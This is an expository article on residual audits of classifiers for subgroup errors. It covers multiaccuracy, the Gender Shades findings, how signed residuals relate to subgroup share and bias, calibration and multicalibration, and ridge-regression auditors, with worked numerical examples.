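# Auditing a classifier for subgroup errors by learning a function that correlates with its residuals

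## What is a residual audit, and what problem does it address?

A residual audit is a method for finding groups on which a machine-learning classifier is systematically wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as photographs, loan applications or patient records into two classes, usually by first computing a number between 0 and 1. The auditor takes a modest set of examples with known correct answers, subtracts each correct answer from the classifier's number, and trains a second, much simpler model to predict these differences, called residuals. If the second model finds a pattern that holds on new examples, the classifier's numbers are too high or too low for some part of the population, and the second model helps locate that part.

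The method doesn't require a list of groups to check or access to the classifier's inner workings. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou turned it into a practical procedure in *Multiaccuracy* (2018). Their main motivation was a study of commercial face-analysis software.

### Accurate overall, poor on a group

In that study, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling in the spring of 2017. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall accuracy ran from 87.9% to 93.7%, which a vendor could plausibly have put in a brochure. Then they split the same results by gender and skin type. The error rates, in percent, were:

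| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The largest gap, IBM's, is 34.4 percentage points. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but between 61% and 72% of the errors. Splitting the faces by one attribute at a time would have made this disparity harder to see. For example, Face++ had a 16.5% error rate on darker faces overall, which averages a very low error rate for men with a very high one for women.

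Older benchmarks could hardly have exposed the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru found that darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of a benchmark the US government released in 2015. A classifier that misclassifies a third of a group that size loses about 1.5 points of overall accuracy, which is easy to overlook.

Vendors responded after a study measured the gap. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three companies in August 2018 and found that error on darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% on the same group.

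This weakness has persisted. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports tests of three gender classifiers on AI-generated faces. Two were least accurate on Black women, at 32.5% and 39.5% on images from an older generator and 58.5% each on images from a newer one. The third stayed at 95.5% or above. The face-matching software that British police use to search their national database has a related problem. In one test, its false-positive rate in certain circumstances reached 5.5% for Black subjects, compared with 0.04% for white subjects, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

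All of these studies found their gaps because researchers had decided beforehand to examine gender together with race or skin type. This approach requires both a hypothesis and labels. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, built a new collection of photographs and had a surgical dermatologist assign the final skin-type labels. The approach does not extend to groups that nobody has thought of. With twenty yes-or-no facts about each person, one can define 77,520 groups by fixing the values of four, and the attribute that matters may not be among the twenty.

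The group can also be a set of questions rather than people. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that attaches a confidence of 0.8 to every answer. Suppose 80% of its answers are correct, so the confidence is right on average, but the other 20% all come from questions on which the model confuses minutes with hours. Every answer to those questions is wrong, yet has a confidence of 0.8. Rescaling the confidence cannot help, because right and wrong answers have the same score, so one has to look at the questions.

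### Score, label and residual

Write x for an input, meaning everything on record about one case. The *score* f(x) is the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1, and rounding it at 1/2 gives the classifier's decision. The *label* y is the correct answer, 0 or 1. The *signed residual* is the difference

f(x) − y

which is positive where the classifier predicts too high and negative where it predicts too low. In the example of the minutes and hours, the label is 1 for a correct answer, so the residual is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 on the bad family and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 everywhere else. Over all questions the two cancel: 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.

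Computing residuals requires only *black-box access* to the classifier, meaning the ability to send it an input and read its output. Buolamwini and Gebru had only this kind of access. They reached all three classifiers through the vendors' public interfaces and could find no description of the training data. Two of the interfaces returned a decision without a score. An audit can still use the decision as a score of 0 or 1, which makes each residual −1, 0 or 1.

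The labels come from the *audit sample*, a small set of labelled examples separate from the *training data* the vendor used to build the classifier. The separation matters because a classifier can fit its training data far better than new examples, making its residuals there misleadingly small. The audit sample should also resemble the population of interest, which the training data may not.

The second model comes from *regression*, the standard family of methods for predicting a number from known features, such as a house's price from its size and location. Here the number to predict is the residual. The learning algorithm is called the *auditor*, and it returns a *test function* h, which assigns every input a value between −1 and 1. The *audit value* is the average of h(x) times the residual. It is large when h tends to be positive where the classifier predicts too high and negative where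 it predicts too low.

### Eight loan applicants

Suppose a bank's classifier predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, and we know whether eight past applicants repaid theirs. We use the simplest kind of test function, an *indicator*, with c(x) = 1 for the self-employed and 0 for everyone else.

| Applicant | Self-employed | Score f(x) | Decision | Label y (1 = repaid) | Residual f(x) − y | c(x) × residual |
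|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.4 | refuse | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| B | yes | 0.4 | refuse | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| C | yes | 0.3 | refuse | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| D | no | 0.4 | refuse | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| E | no | 0.3 | refuse | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| F | no | 0.3 | refuse | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| G | no | 0.2 | refuse | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| H | no | 0.7 | grant | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |

The residuals add up to zero, so the scores are right on average. Six of the eight decisions are correct. Both mistakes involve self-employed applicants who would have repaid.

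The last column adds up to −0.9, and dividing by all eight applicants gives an audit value of −0.9 / 8 = −0.1125. The minus sign means that the scores of the self-employed are too low. The negated function, which is −1 for the self-employed and 0 for the rest, has an audit value of +0.1125. A class of tests normally contains the negation of each of its members, so that a positive audit value can reveal scores that are too low as well as scores that are too high.

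Now take a function that equals +1 for each applicant in the table with a positive residual and −1 for each with a negative one. Its audit value is the average size of the residuals, 3.0 / 8 = 0.375, more than three times the previous function's. But it is useless because it only memorizes the signs of these eight residuals and can't predict the sign for a ninth applicant. An auditor with enough freedom in choosing a function can always find one like this. An audit therefore needs *fresh data*, meaning labelled examples that neither the classifier nor the auditor has used. On fresh data, the memorized function scores about zero. The indicator for the self-employed keeps its value if the pattern is real, but eight people are far too few to show whether it is.

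### Multiaccuracy

The average in the table is a *sample* value. The audit is about the *population* value, the same average over everyone to whom the classifier might be applied, which we write as E[…]. Let C be a class of test functions, and let α (alpha) be the tolerance, the largest audit value we are prepared to accept. Kim and colleagues call a classifier f *multiaccurate* for C and α if

E[ c(x) · (f(x) − y) ] ≤ α for every c in C.

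The published version, *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), uses the absolute value of the average. The two definitions are equivalent if C contains the negation of each of its members.

The protection multiaccuracy offers depends on the choice of C. If C holds only the indicators of men and women, multiaccuracy constrains two averages and leaves darker-skinned women unprotected. If C holds every function, it includes the one that equals +1 wherever the classifier predicts too high and −1 wherever it predicts too low, so the condition forces the average size of the residual below α. That requires near-perfect prediction, which nobody can achieve from a small sample. Kim and colleagues choose classes between these extremes that an algorithm can feasibly learn. One of their examples is the class of all conjunctions of four features, which covers the 77,520 groups counted above, including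 overlapping ones, without anyone having to name them.

*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes the condition geometrically. It treats functions as vectors, with the average product of two functions as their inner product. At a tolerance of zero, the residual is at right angles to every test in C. The classifier may still differ from the truth, but only in ways that no test in C or weighted sum of those tests can detect.

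### Passing an audit

Multiaccuracy is a statement about every function in a class, and nobody checks it directly when the class is large. In practice one runs an auditor and examines the single function it returns. Kim and colleagues therefore give a separate definition. Let A be the auditor and D the audit sample. The auditor receives the examples in D with their residuals and returns h = A(D; f − y). The classifier *passes* the audit by A with tolerance α if

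E[ h(x) · (f(x) − y) ] ≤ α.

The left-hand side looks almost the same as before, but "for every c in C" is gone. Whether a classifier passes now depends on a single function, which the algorithm learns from the sample it receives, so the same classifier can pass with one sample and fail with another.

How informative a pass is depends on how well the auditor searches. If the auditor always returns h(x) = 0, the audit value is zero for any classifier, so every classifier passes. Suppose instead that the auditor computes the sample value of every test in C and returns the test with the largest, and that sample and population values differ by at most ε (epsilon) for every test. The returned test has a sample value at least as high as that of the test with the largest population value, so its population value is at most 2ε below that maximum. A classifier that passes at tolerance α is therefore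 multiaccurate at tolerance α + 2ε. Passing this audit is nearly equivalent to being multiaccurate, but the auditor has to try every test. Kim and colleagues instead use ridge regression and decision trees, which search more efficiently without trying every test.

A failed audit is more conclusive than a passed one. If h has a population value above α, the classifier violates multiaccuracy for every class that contains h, however the auditor found h. The auditor may still be uncertain whether the population value is above α, but can estimate it to any desired accuracy with enough fresh labeled data.

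The 2019 version leaves out the definition of passing. Kim and colleagues instead assume that the auditor learns the class C and speak of multiaccuracy throughout, which is tidier. But a particular algorithm may not meet that assumption on a particular sample, and the 2018 definition has the advantage of applying either way.

### Where the idea comes from

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the condition to the study of fair prediction in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They call a predictor "accurate in expectation" on a group if its average prediction for that group is within α of the group's average true probability. Their "multi-AE", which Kim and colleagues spell out as "multi-accuracy-in-expectation", requires this for every group in a collection.

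Hébert-Johnson and colleagues average within the group, while the later definition of the audit value averages over the whole population. They also measure against each person's true probability, which nobody observes, while the audit uses the label. Using labels doesn't change the population average, because labels average out to the true probabilities, but it adds noise in a sample.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this notion as a preliminary step and considered it too weak on its own. If every member of a group has a true probability of one half, a predictor that assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half is accurate in expectation, even though it gives different predictions to people with the same probability. Their main proposal, *multicalibration*, rules this out by requiring predictions to be right on average at each predicted value within every group.

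They also credit the algorithm for reaching multi-AE to 2009 work by Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. The work was about when a simple function can replace a complicated one without any test in a given class being able to distinguish them, and was unrelated to fairness. Casacuberta and colleagues note that this condition is equivalent to multiaccuracy.

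Kim and colleagues turned the weaker notion, multiaccuracy, into a practical tool. They adapted it from predicted probabilities to yes-or-no classification, used off-the-shelf regression to search for groups on which the classifier does badly, and assumed nothing about how the classifier was produced. The classifier could even have been built to discriminate against one group while looking fair overall. Casacuberta and colleagues rank multiaccuracy as the weakest of three notions, below multiaccuracy combined with overall calibration and below full multicalibration. Their main argument for it is that it takes little computation, since ordinary least-squares regression over a class of functions already yields predictions that are multiaccurate for that class.

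## What does a correlation with the signed residual say about a subgroup's errors?

In the table of loan applicants, the indicator for self-employed applicants had an audit value of −0.1125. Three of the eight applicants are self-employed, and their scores are too low by 0.3 on average, so the audit value is 3/8 × (−0.3).

### Share times bias

The same product appears for any subgroup S. Its indicator c(x) is 0 outside S, so only members of S contribute to the average, and

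E[ c(x) · (f(x) − y) ] = γ · b.

Here γ (gamma) is the *subgroup share*, the fraction of the population that belongs to S, and b is the *subgroup bias*, the average signed residual within S. An audit with tolerance α therefore overlooks any bias up to α/γ. With α = 0.01, the threshold rises quickly as the group shrinks:

| Subgroup share | Bias above which the audit fails |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 |
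| 20% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.20 |
| 2% | 0.50 |
| 1% or less | no bias is large enough |

The last row follows because a residual can't exceed 1. On a benchmark where darker-skinned women make up 4.4% of the faces, their scores would have to be off by about 0.23 on average for this audit to detect the error.

An auditor who wants the same protection within every group can tighten the tolerance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure population averages to within α · γ to keep the bias below α in every group whose share is at least γ. Another option is to change the population, since doubling a group's share doubles its audit value. Kim and colleagues suggest that the audit distribution could be "aspirational", with more people from historically disadvantaged groups than the real population has.

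The product of a subgroup's share and its bias treats a bias of 0.02 on half the population as equally serious to a bias of 0.20 on a twentieth of it, which is a judgment about what matters. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) uses the same weighting for a different criterion, multiplying a group's share by the disparity in how often it receives a positive decision.

When h is an indicator, the two factors are easy to separate, because counting a group's members requires no labels. Auditors often return functions with intermediate values, which act like partial membership. The audit value is then the average of |h| times the average of the residuals weighted by |h|, with the residuals' signs reversed where h is negative.

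How bias relates to wrong decisions depends on whether the classifier returns decisions or scores. If it returns only decisions, b is the fraction of false positives in the group minus the fraction of false negatives, so the error rate is at least |b|. If it returns scores, the bias tells us less about errors. When everyone in a group has label 0 and a score of 0.45, the bias is 0.45 but every decision is correct. Only a bias larger than 1/2 in size guarantees wrong decisions. A correct decision has a residual of at most 1/2 in size and a wrong one at most 1, so the error rate must be at least 2|b| − 1. The error rate can also be much larger than |b|. The self-employed applicants had a bias of −0.3, but two of their three decisions were wrong.

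### Why the residual keeps its sign

It may seem odd to look for errors with a quantity that can be negative. The reason is that many outcomes are partly random. Write p\*(x) for the true probability that an input x has label 1. Once x is fixed, h(x) and f(x) are fixed too, and only y still varies, with an average of p\*(x). So

E[ h(x) · (f(x) − y) ] = E[ h(x) · (f(x) − p\*(x)) ].

The random part of the label drops out, leaving the difference between the score and the best possible score.

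Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example in which an algorithm forecasts the probability of rain on each of ten winter days a year ahead, giving 0.8 for city A and 0.2 for city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. We can add city C, with a forecast of 0.6 and six days of rain, and city D, with a forecast of 0.2 and no rain. We assume the ten days are typical of the long run.

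| City | Forecast | Rainy days | Average signed residual | Average absolute residual | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.32 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 of 10 | 0 | 0.32 | 2 |
| C | 0.6 | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.48 | 4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 of 10 | +0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |

D is the only city with a bad forecast and the only one with a nonzero signed residual, but it ranks best in the last two columns. C ranks worst in both, although nobody could improve on its forecast with the information available.

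Many methods for finding failing subgroups use unsigned measures. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), an error slice is traditionally defined as a subgroup whose average loss exceeds the overall average by some threshold. With the error rate as the loss, the overall average in the table is 20%, so a threshold of 10 points would flag C but not D. Flagging C this way helps in deciding which cases to send to a human, but it doesn't show that the classifier is at fault.

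The average squared residual also can't distinguish a subgroup's systematic errors from noise. Dey and colleagues split it into outcome noise, information that the score hides, and an error that rescaling the score could remove. In their example of the language model that confuses minutes with hours, the average squared residual is 0.16, all of it hidden information. If every answer instead had an independent 80% chance of being correct, the average would also be 0.16, all of it noise. The signed residual distinguishes the two cases, because the indicator for questions about minutes and hours has an audit value of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the first case and zero in the second.

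The rain example also shows why a test function may depend on the input but not on the label. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine the mayor of city A complaining that A's sunny days had a forecast of 0.8 while B's had 0.2. The complaint is true, but nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance. Some fairness criteria make the mayor's comparison by requiring similar average scores, or similar false-positive rates, across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that a difference in these rates does not necessarily indicate discrimination when outcomes are uncertain. They also acknowledge that if past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries, the group's true probability of repaying a loan reflects that injustice, and one may want to depart from it on purpose. A residual audit does not address this concern, because it measures predictions against the true probabilities.

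Unlike randomness in the outcomes, mistakes in recording the labels don't average out. Suppose a fraction η (eta) of a group's labels are flipped at random. The average recorded label for an input x is then p\*(x) + η · (1 − 2p\*(x)), which equals p\*(x) only where p\*(x) is one half. If everyone in the group truly has label 0 and 10% of the records wrongly have a 1, a perfect classifier has a bias of −0.1. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) warns that label errors in test data make a fairness audit unreliable. Label errors also affect criteria based on error rates. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) points out that when groups differ in label noise, even the best possible classifier violates equalized odds, the requirement that groups have equal false-positive and false-negative rates. Kim and colleagues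 corrected the sex and race labels in one of their face data sets before using it.

### How opposite errors cancel

Because the residuals are signed, errors in opposite directions offset each other. In a group of twenty people, for example, ten might have a score of 0.9 and label 0, so their residuals are +0.9. The other ten might have a score of 0.1 and label 1, so theirs are −0.9. All twenty decisions are wrong, but the subgroup bias is zero, so the group's indicator has an audit value of zero no matter how large the group is.

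Cancellation also means that a classifier can become more accurate and fail an audit it used to pass. Suppose half of a population has label 1, the other half has label 0, and everyone has a score of 1/2. If the score rises to 1 for everyone with label 1 and stays the same for the rest, no prediction gets worse, and the average absolute residual falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But the average signed residual rises from 0 to 0.25, because nothing offsets the errors on the other half anymore. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, use this construction to prove that a predictor can be nearly as good as the best function in a class, under a broad family of loss functions, and still be off by at least 1/4 on average.

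Kim and colleagues' remedy is to audit the inputs with f(x) > 1/2 and those with f(x) ≤ 1/2 separately, in addition to auditing everyone. The split requires only querying the classifier. They reason that false positives and false negatives may have very different causes, each simple enough for the auditor to find separately. Their correction algorithm uses the same split. If the twenty people above make up 10% of the population, each half of the group is 5% of it, and the audit values become +0.045 and −0.045. Both would fail the audit at a tolerance of 0.01, the negative one when the auditor uses the negated indicator.

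The split also ties the bias to the error rate. Among members of S with scores above 1/2, the decision is always 1, so the error rate is the fraction with label 0. A little rearranging gives

error rate = average of (1 − f(x)) + b for scores above 1/2,

error rate = average of f(x) − b for scores of 1/2 or below,

where b is the bias within that half of the group. The first term in each line is the error rate that the scores themselves imply, since a score of 0.9 leaves a 10% chance of label 0. The bias is the discrepancy between the implied and the actual error rate. If it is zero in both halves, one can calculate the group's error rate from the scores alone, without any labels.

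Classifiers that return only decisions lose this benefit. A positive decision is treated as a score of 1, which implies an error rate of zero, so the bias among positive decisions is the fraction that are false positives, including those caused by noise. If the probability of rain in city A is 0.8 every day, a forecaster who always answers "rain" has a bias of +0.2 there. The audit correctly detects that a score of 1 is too high, but no other decision would do better.

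Dey and colleagues simulated errors that cancel at each score level and errors that cancel within each subgroup. In the first simulation, each case had a base rate of 0.35 or 0.65, which was also its score. The true probability was 0.05 above the base rate in one subgroup and 0.05 below it in the other, and the subgroups were equally large, so the errors cancelled at each score level. With 100 labelled cases, a test that used only score levels raised an alarm in 4.9% of runs, about the 5% expected for a classifier with no errors. A test that compared the subgroups raised one in 19.4%. In the second simulation, they removed the difference between the subgroups and made the scores too extreme, which turned 0.65 into about 0.71 and 0.35 into about 0.29. These errors cancel within each subgroup, so comparing the subgroups would not reveal them. The test on score levels detected them in 67.7%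 of runs with 500 labelled cases. Splitting the scores at 1/2 would expose these errors too, because it separates the scores that are too high from those that are too low.

### When a small audit value limits the error rate

A group can have a high error rate even when the audit value for its indicator is small, as in the example of the twenty people. But Kim and colleagues prove that multiaccuracy limits the group's error rate if the class C contains a function that nearly predicts the labels inside the group.

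Let ŷ(x) = 1 − 2y(x), which is +1 for label 0 and −1 for label 1, and let ŷ_S(x) equal ŷ(x) inside S and 0 outside. Suppose that S has a share of at least γ and that some c in C is close to this function, with E[ |c(x) − ŷ_S(x)| ] ≤ τ (tau). Their Proposition 1 states that if f is multiaccurate for C with tolerance α, then

error rate of f on S ≤ 2(α + τ)/γ.

The proof has four steps.

1. Inside S, the product ŷ(x) · (f(x) − y) is the size of the residual. For label 0 it is f(x), and for label 1 it is 1 − f(x). Nothing can cancel any more.
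2. Wherever f decides wrongly, that size is at least 1/2, and elsewhere it is at least 0. So the audit value of ŷ_S is at least half the fraction of the population that is both in S and misclassified.
3. Replacing ŷ_S with c changes the audit value by at most τ, because residuals are at most 1 in size.
4. Multiaccuracy caps the audit value of c at α. The misclassified fraction is therefore at most 2(α + τ), and dividing by the share of S gives the bound.

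With α = τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.2, the bound is 2 × 0.02 / 0.2 = 20%. It rises to 80% for a group with a 5% share, and to 100% at a 4% share, where it no longer limits the error rate. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% in the group with γ = 0.2, α + τ would have to be at most 0.005.

The condition on c is demanding. The indicator of S meets it with τ = 0 only if everyone in S has label 0. Suppose instead that c is +1 or −1 inside S and 0 outside, and has the wrong sign for a fraction q of the group. Each wrong sign contributes a difference of 2, so τ = 2qγ and the bound becomes 2α/γ + 4q. In the example, τ = 0.01 corresponds to q = 2.5%. So the class must already contain a simple rule that gets 97.5% of the group right, and the proposition then guarantees only that f gets at least 80% right. It is best read as ruling out very poor performance by f on a group that a simple rule classifies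 almost perfectly.

### What noisy labels leave of the guarantee

Proposition 1 also treats the label as a fixed function of the input, so two people with identical records always have the same label. This is reasonable for recognizing what a photograph shows but not for predicting loan repayment. The four steps still work with random labels, since they hold for every pair of input and label, but a suitable c is harder to find. If a fraction η of the labels in S differ from the likelier label for their input, then no function of the input can get closer to ŷ_S than τ = 2ηγ, and the bound can be no better than 2α/γ + 4η. With 5% noise the bound is at least 20%, and with 25% noise it is at least 100%, even though the best possible classifier would have error rates of only 5% and 25%.

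Casacuberta and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that the weakness is real and not just the result of a loose proof. They measure how well a function c predicts by its correlation with the labels, the average of c(x) · (2y − 1), which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. If the best test in the class has correlation a, and f is multiaccurate with tolerance zero, then the rescaled scores 2f(x) − 1 have a correlation of at least 2a − 1. This guarantee falls to zero when a is 1/2, the correlation of a rule with a 25% error rate. They also construct a case in which the best test has a correlation of at least 1/2, but no transformation of a multiaccurate predictor's scores does better than guessing.

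A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 200 of 400 people have some feature. The label is 1 for 150 of the people with the feature and 50 of those without it, so predicting the label from the feature alone is wrong for 100 people. Suppose f also gives a score of 1 to 150 people in the first group and 50 in the second, and 0 to everyone else. But the 50 people in the first group with score 0 all have label 1, and the 50 in the second group with score 1 all have label 0. The average score equals the average label in each group, so every test based on the feature has an audit value of zero. Yet f is wrong for 200 people, and only half of those with score 1 have label 1.

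The split at 1/2 detects this. People with a score of 1 make up half of the population and have a bias of +0.5, so the audit value is 0.25. Casacuberta and colleagues get a general guarantee by adding *calibration*, the requirement that the average label among all inputs with score v is v. The rounded decisions of a calibrated and multiaccurate predictor correlate with the labels at least as well as the best test in the class, up to the tolerances. In the example, such a classifier would be wrong for at most 100 people.

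### What multicalibration adds

Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study this combination of multiaccuracy with calibration over the whole population. Multicalibration asks for more, because predictions must be calibrated within every group of the class. The difference matters when two groups have opposite errors at the same scores. Suppose a classifier serves two regions with 100 people each:

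| Region | Score | People | Fraction with label 1 | Bias | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.2 | 50 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 40% |
| North | 0.8 | 50 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 40% |
| South | 0.2 | 50 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0% |
| South | 0.8 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0% |

The biases cancel within each region, so the classifier is multiaccurate for the two regions. They also cancel across the regions at each score, so it is calibrated overall. But it isn't multicalibrated, because in the north the actual probability is 0.6 when the score is 0.8, and the decisions there are wrong twice as often as the scores imply.

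The split at 1/2 would also find this, since there are only two scores and the split separates them. With more scores, it can miss biases that cancel. Suppose half of the northerners with scores above 1/2 have a score of 0.6 and a true probability of 0.7, and the other half have a score of 0.9 and a true probability of 0.8. The decisions at 1/2 are unaffected, and their error rate is the 25% that the scores imply. But a bank that lends only to people with scores above 0.85 would expect 10% of these loans to fail, when 20% would. So the split provides much of what multicalibration would for yes-or-no decisions at 1/2, but anyone who uses the scores themselves or a different cutoff needs multicalibration.

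Multicalibration is harder to check because it divides each group by score level. If a group makes up 20% of the population and is spread evenly over ten score levels, each cell contains 2% of the population. At a tolerance of 0.01 on the population average, a cell's bias has to exceed 0.5 to be noticed. Lu and colleagues prove that achieving multicalibration also takes more labelled examples than achieving calibrated multiaccuracy, unless the class of tests is very large.

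Conditioning on the score also does not make up for a poor class of tests. In the example from Dey and colleagues, the language model is perfectly calibrated, and only a test function that picks out the questions about minutes and hours reveals its errors.

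## How does ridge regression find the subgroups?

Ridge regression finds a test function by fitting a weighted sum of an input's features to the residuals. Kim and colleagues used it to audit a gender classifier on photographs of faces.

### From residuals to a ranking

The procedure has five steps.

1. Represent each input as a list of numbers, its *feature vector*, which we also write as x. For a loan applicant these could be income, age and some yes-or-no facts. For photographs, Kim and colleagues used an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the image.
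2. Query the classifier on each of the n audit examples and compute the residuals rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ.
3. Find the weights w, one per feature, that minimize (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖². The first term is the average squared error of the fit. The second is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and λ (lambda) sets its strength.
4. Divide the fitted function w · x by its largest absolute value on the audit sample, and cut off any new values outside the range from −1 to 1. The result is the test function h.
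5. Estimate the audit value of h on fresh data, rank inputs by h(x) or by its size, and look at the ones at the top.

The minimization in step 3 has a closed form:

w = (M + λI)⁻¹ g, with g = (1/n) Σ rᵢxᵢ and M = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The vector g holds the sample audit value of each feature on its own. The matrix M holds the average product of each pair of features, and I is the identity matrix. With d features, the auditor solves d linear equations, however many groups those features can define. Most software also fits a constant, the *intercept*, and does not penalize it. This is equivalent to subtracting the averages from the features and residuals first, so the entries of g become covariances.

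Suppose the fit exactly matches a group with share γ and bias b, so it equals b inside the group and 0 elsewhere. The scaling in step 4 then changes its audit value from γb² to γ|b|. For a 5% share and a bias of 0.2, the value rises from 0.002 to 0.01.

### Why least squares finds correlation

The auditor wants a large average product with the residual, while regression minimizes a squared error. Expanding the square connects the two:

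average of (r − h)² = average of r² − 2 · (average of h · r) + average of h².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on h, so among functions with the same average square, the one with the smallest error has the largest audit value. If h can be rescaled freely, its smallest possible error is (1 − ρ²) times the average of r², where ρ (rho) is the correlation between h and r, computed without subtracting their means. Least squares with no penalty therefore returns the linear function that has the highest correlation with the residual.

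This search is easy because h can take intermediate values. In the 2019 version of their paper, Kim and colleagues point out that using real-valued tests instead of yes-or-no ones gives efficient algorithms with provable multiaccuracy for linear functions.

With a large penalty, ridge regression approximately finds the function with the largest audit value (or the largest covariance, if there is an intercept) for a given length of the weight vector. When λ is much larger than the entries of M, the closed form is close to g/λ, so w points nearly in the direction of g, the average of residual times features. The audit value of w · x is w · g, which is largest for a given length of w when w points along g.

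### A small and a large penalty

Suppose the only features are indicators for two groups that don't overlap, and there is no intercept. Group A is 5% of the population and has a bias of 0.4. Group B is 40% of the population and has a bias of 0.1. Then g = (0.02, 0.04), M is diagonal with the shares 0.05 and 0.40 as its entries, and each weight is share × bias / (share + λ).

| Penalty λ | Weight of A | Weight of B | h on A | h on B | Audit value of h |
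|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.098 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.032 |
| 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0038 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.050 |

With the small penalty, the weights are close to the biases, so the small group with severe errors ranks first. With the large penalty, the weights are nearly proportional to each group's share of the data times its bias, so the large group with mild errors ranks first. The penalty therefore determines which group someone finds if they inspect only the top of the ranking.

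The audit value in the last column is largest at λ = 0.3, between the two extremes. Among functions with values between −1 and 1, the best choice is 1 on both groups, and ridge regression returns it only at this penalty. Ridge regression penalizes large weights instead of limiting the function's values, as the definition of a test function does, so a low audit value for one ridge fit does not prove that every linear test function has a low one. It therefore makes sense to try several penalties.

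The penalty shrinks the weight of a small group more than that of a large one. A smaller penalty can therefore make badly served minorities easier to find, but it also lets the model fit more noise. In an audit sample of 200, group A has about ten members, and their average residual could be far from 0.4 by chance. The penalty also helps when two features are nearly identical, since an unpenalized fit can give them huge weights of opposite sign to match a few stray residuals.

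### Groups that no feature names

In the example each group had its own feature, but usually the auditor only has features that are more common inside the group than outside it. Suppose the average residual is b for everyone in a group S and zero for everyone else, regardless of their features. Then, apart from noise, the unpenalized fit to the residuals is b times the fit from regressing membership in S on the same features. The auditor can therefore estimate that membership fit, up to the factor b, without membership labels.

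Take the self-employed applicants again, with their bias of −0.3, and suppose they make up 20% of the population. The records don't show who is self-employed. But 80% of the self-employed have a business account, compared with 10% of the others, and the same percentages hold for having an income that varies from month to month. Within each of the two groups, the features are independent of each other. Least squares with an intercept gives:

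| Features present | Fitted residual | Share of population | Of these, self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.26 | 13.6% | 94% |
| One | −0.13 | 20.8% | 31% |
| Neither | 0.00 | 65.6% | 1% |

Nearly all the applicants with the most negative values are self-employed, though the function only sums two other features. If either feature were used alone, two thirds of the lowest-ranked applicants would be self-employed.

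An autoencoder's features have no names, so a person has to interpret the auditor by looking at the inputs rather than the weights. Kim and colleagues ranked a set of test faces by |h(x)|, using an auditor that had no information on race or gender. The three highest-scoring faces were all women, both black and white. The faces with values near zero were all men in suits, so Kim and colleagues suggested that the classifier treats a suit as strong evidence of a man. When they audited again after one round of correction, the highest-scoring faces were all dark-skinned women. A few photographs can fit several descriptions, so I would treat any such interpretation as a hypothesis and check it by labelling more faces. In this case, the existing labels support the interpretation about women, though not necessarily the one about suits.

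A weighted sum of features can miss a group defined only by a combination of them, which is the main reason to use decision trees as well.

### Fitting the derivative of the log loss

For the faces, Kim and colleagues did not fit the residual itself. Their target was the derivative, with respect to the score, of the *log loss*, a standard measure of error that equals −log f(x) when the label is 1 and −log(1 − f(x)) when it is 0. The derivative is

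1 / (1 − f(x) − y),

which is 1/(1 − f(x)) for label 0 and −1/f(x) for label 1. It has the same sign as the residual, and its size is 1/(1 − |r|). A residual of 0.5 becomes 2, one of 0.9 becomes 10, and one of 0.99 becomes 100. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the fit.

Random labels still average out. If the true probability at x is p\*(x), the average of the target at x is

(f(x) − p\*(x)) / (f(x) · (1 − f(x))).

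This is the bias at x, multiplied by 4 for a score of 1/2 and by about 101 for a score of 0.99.

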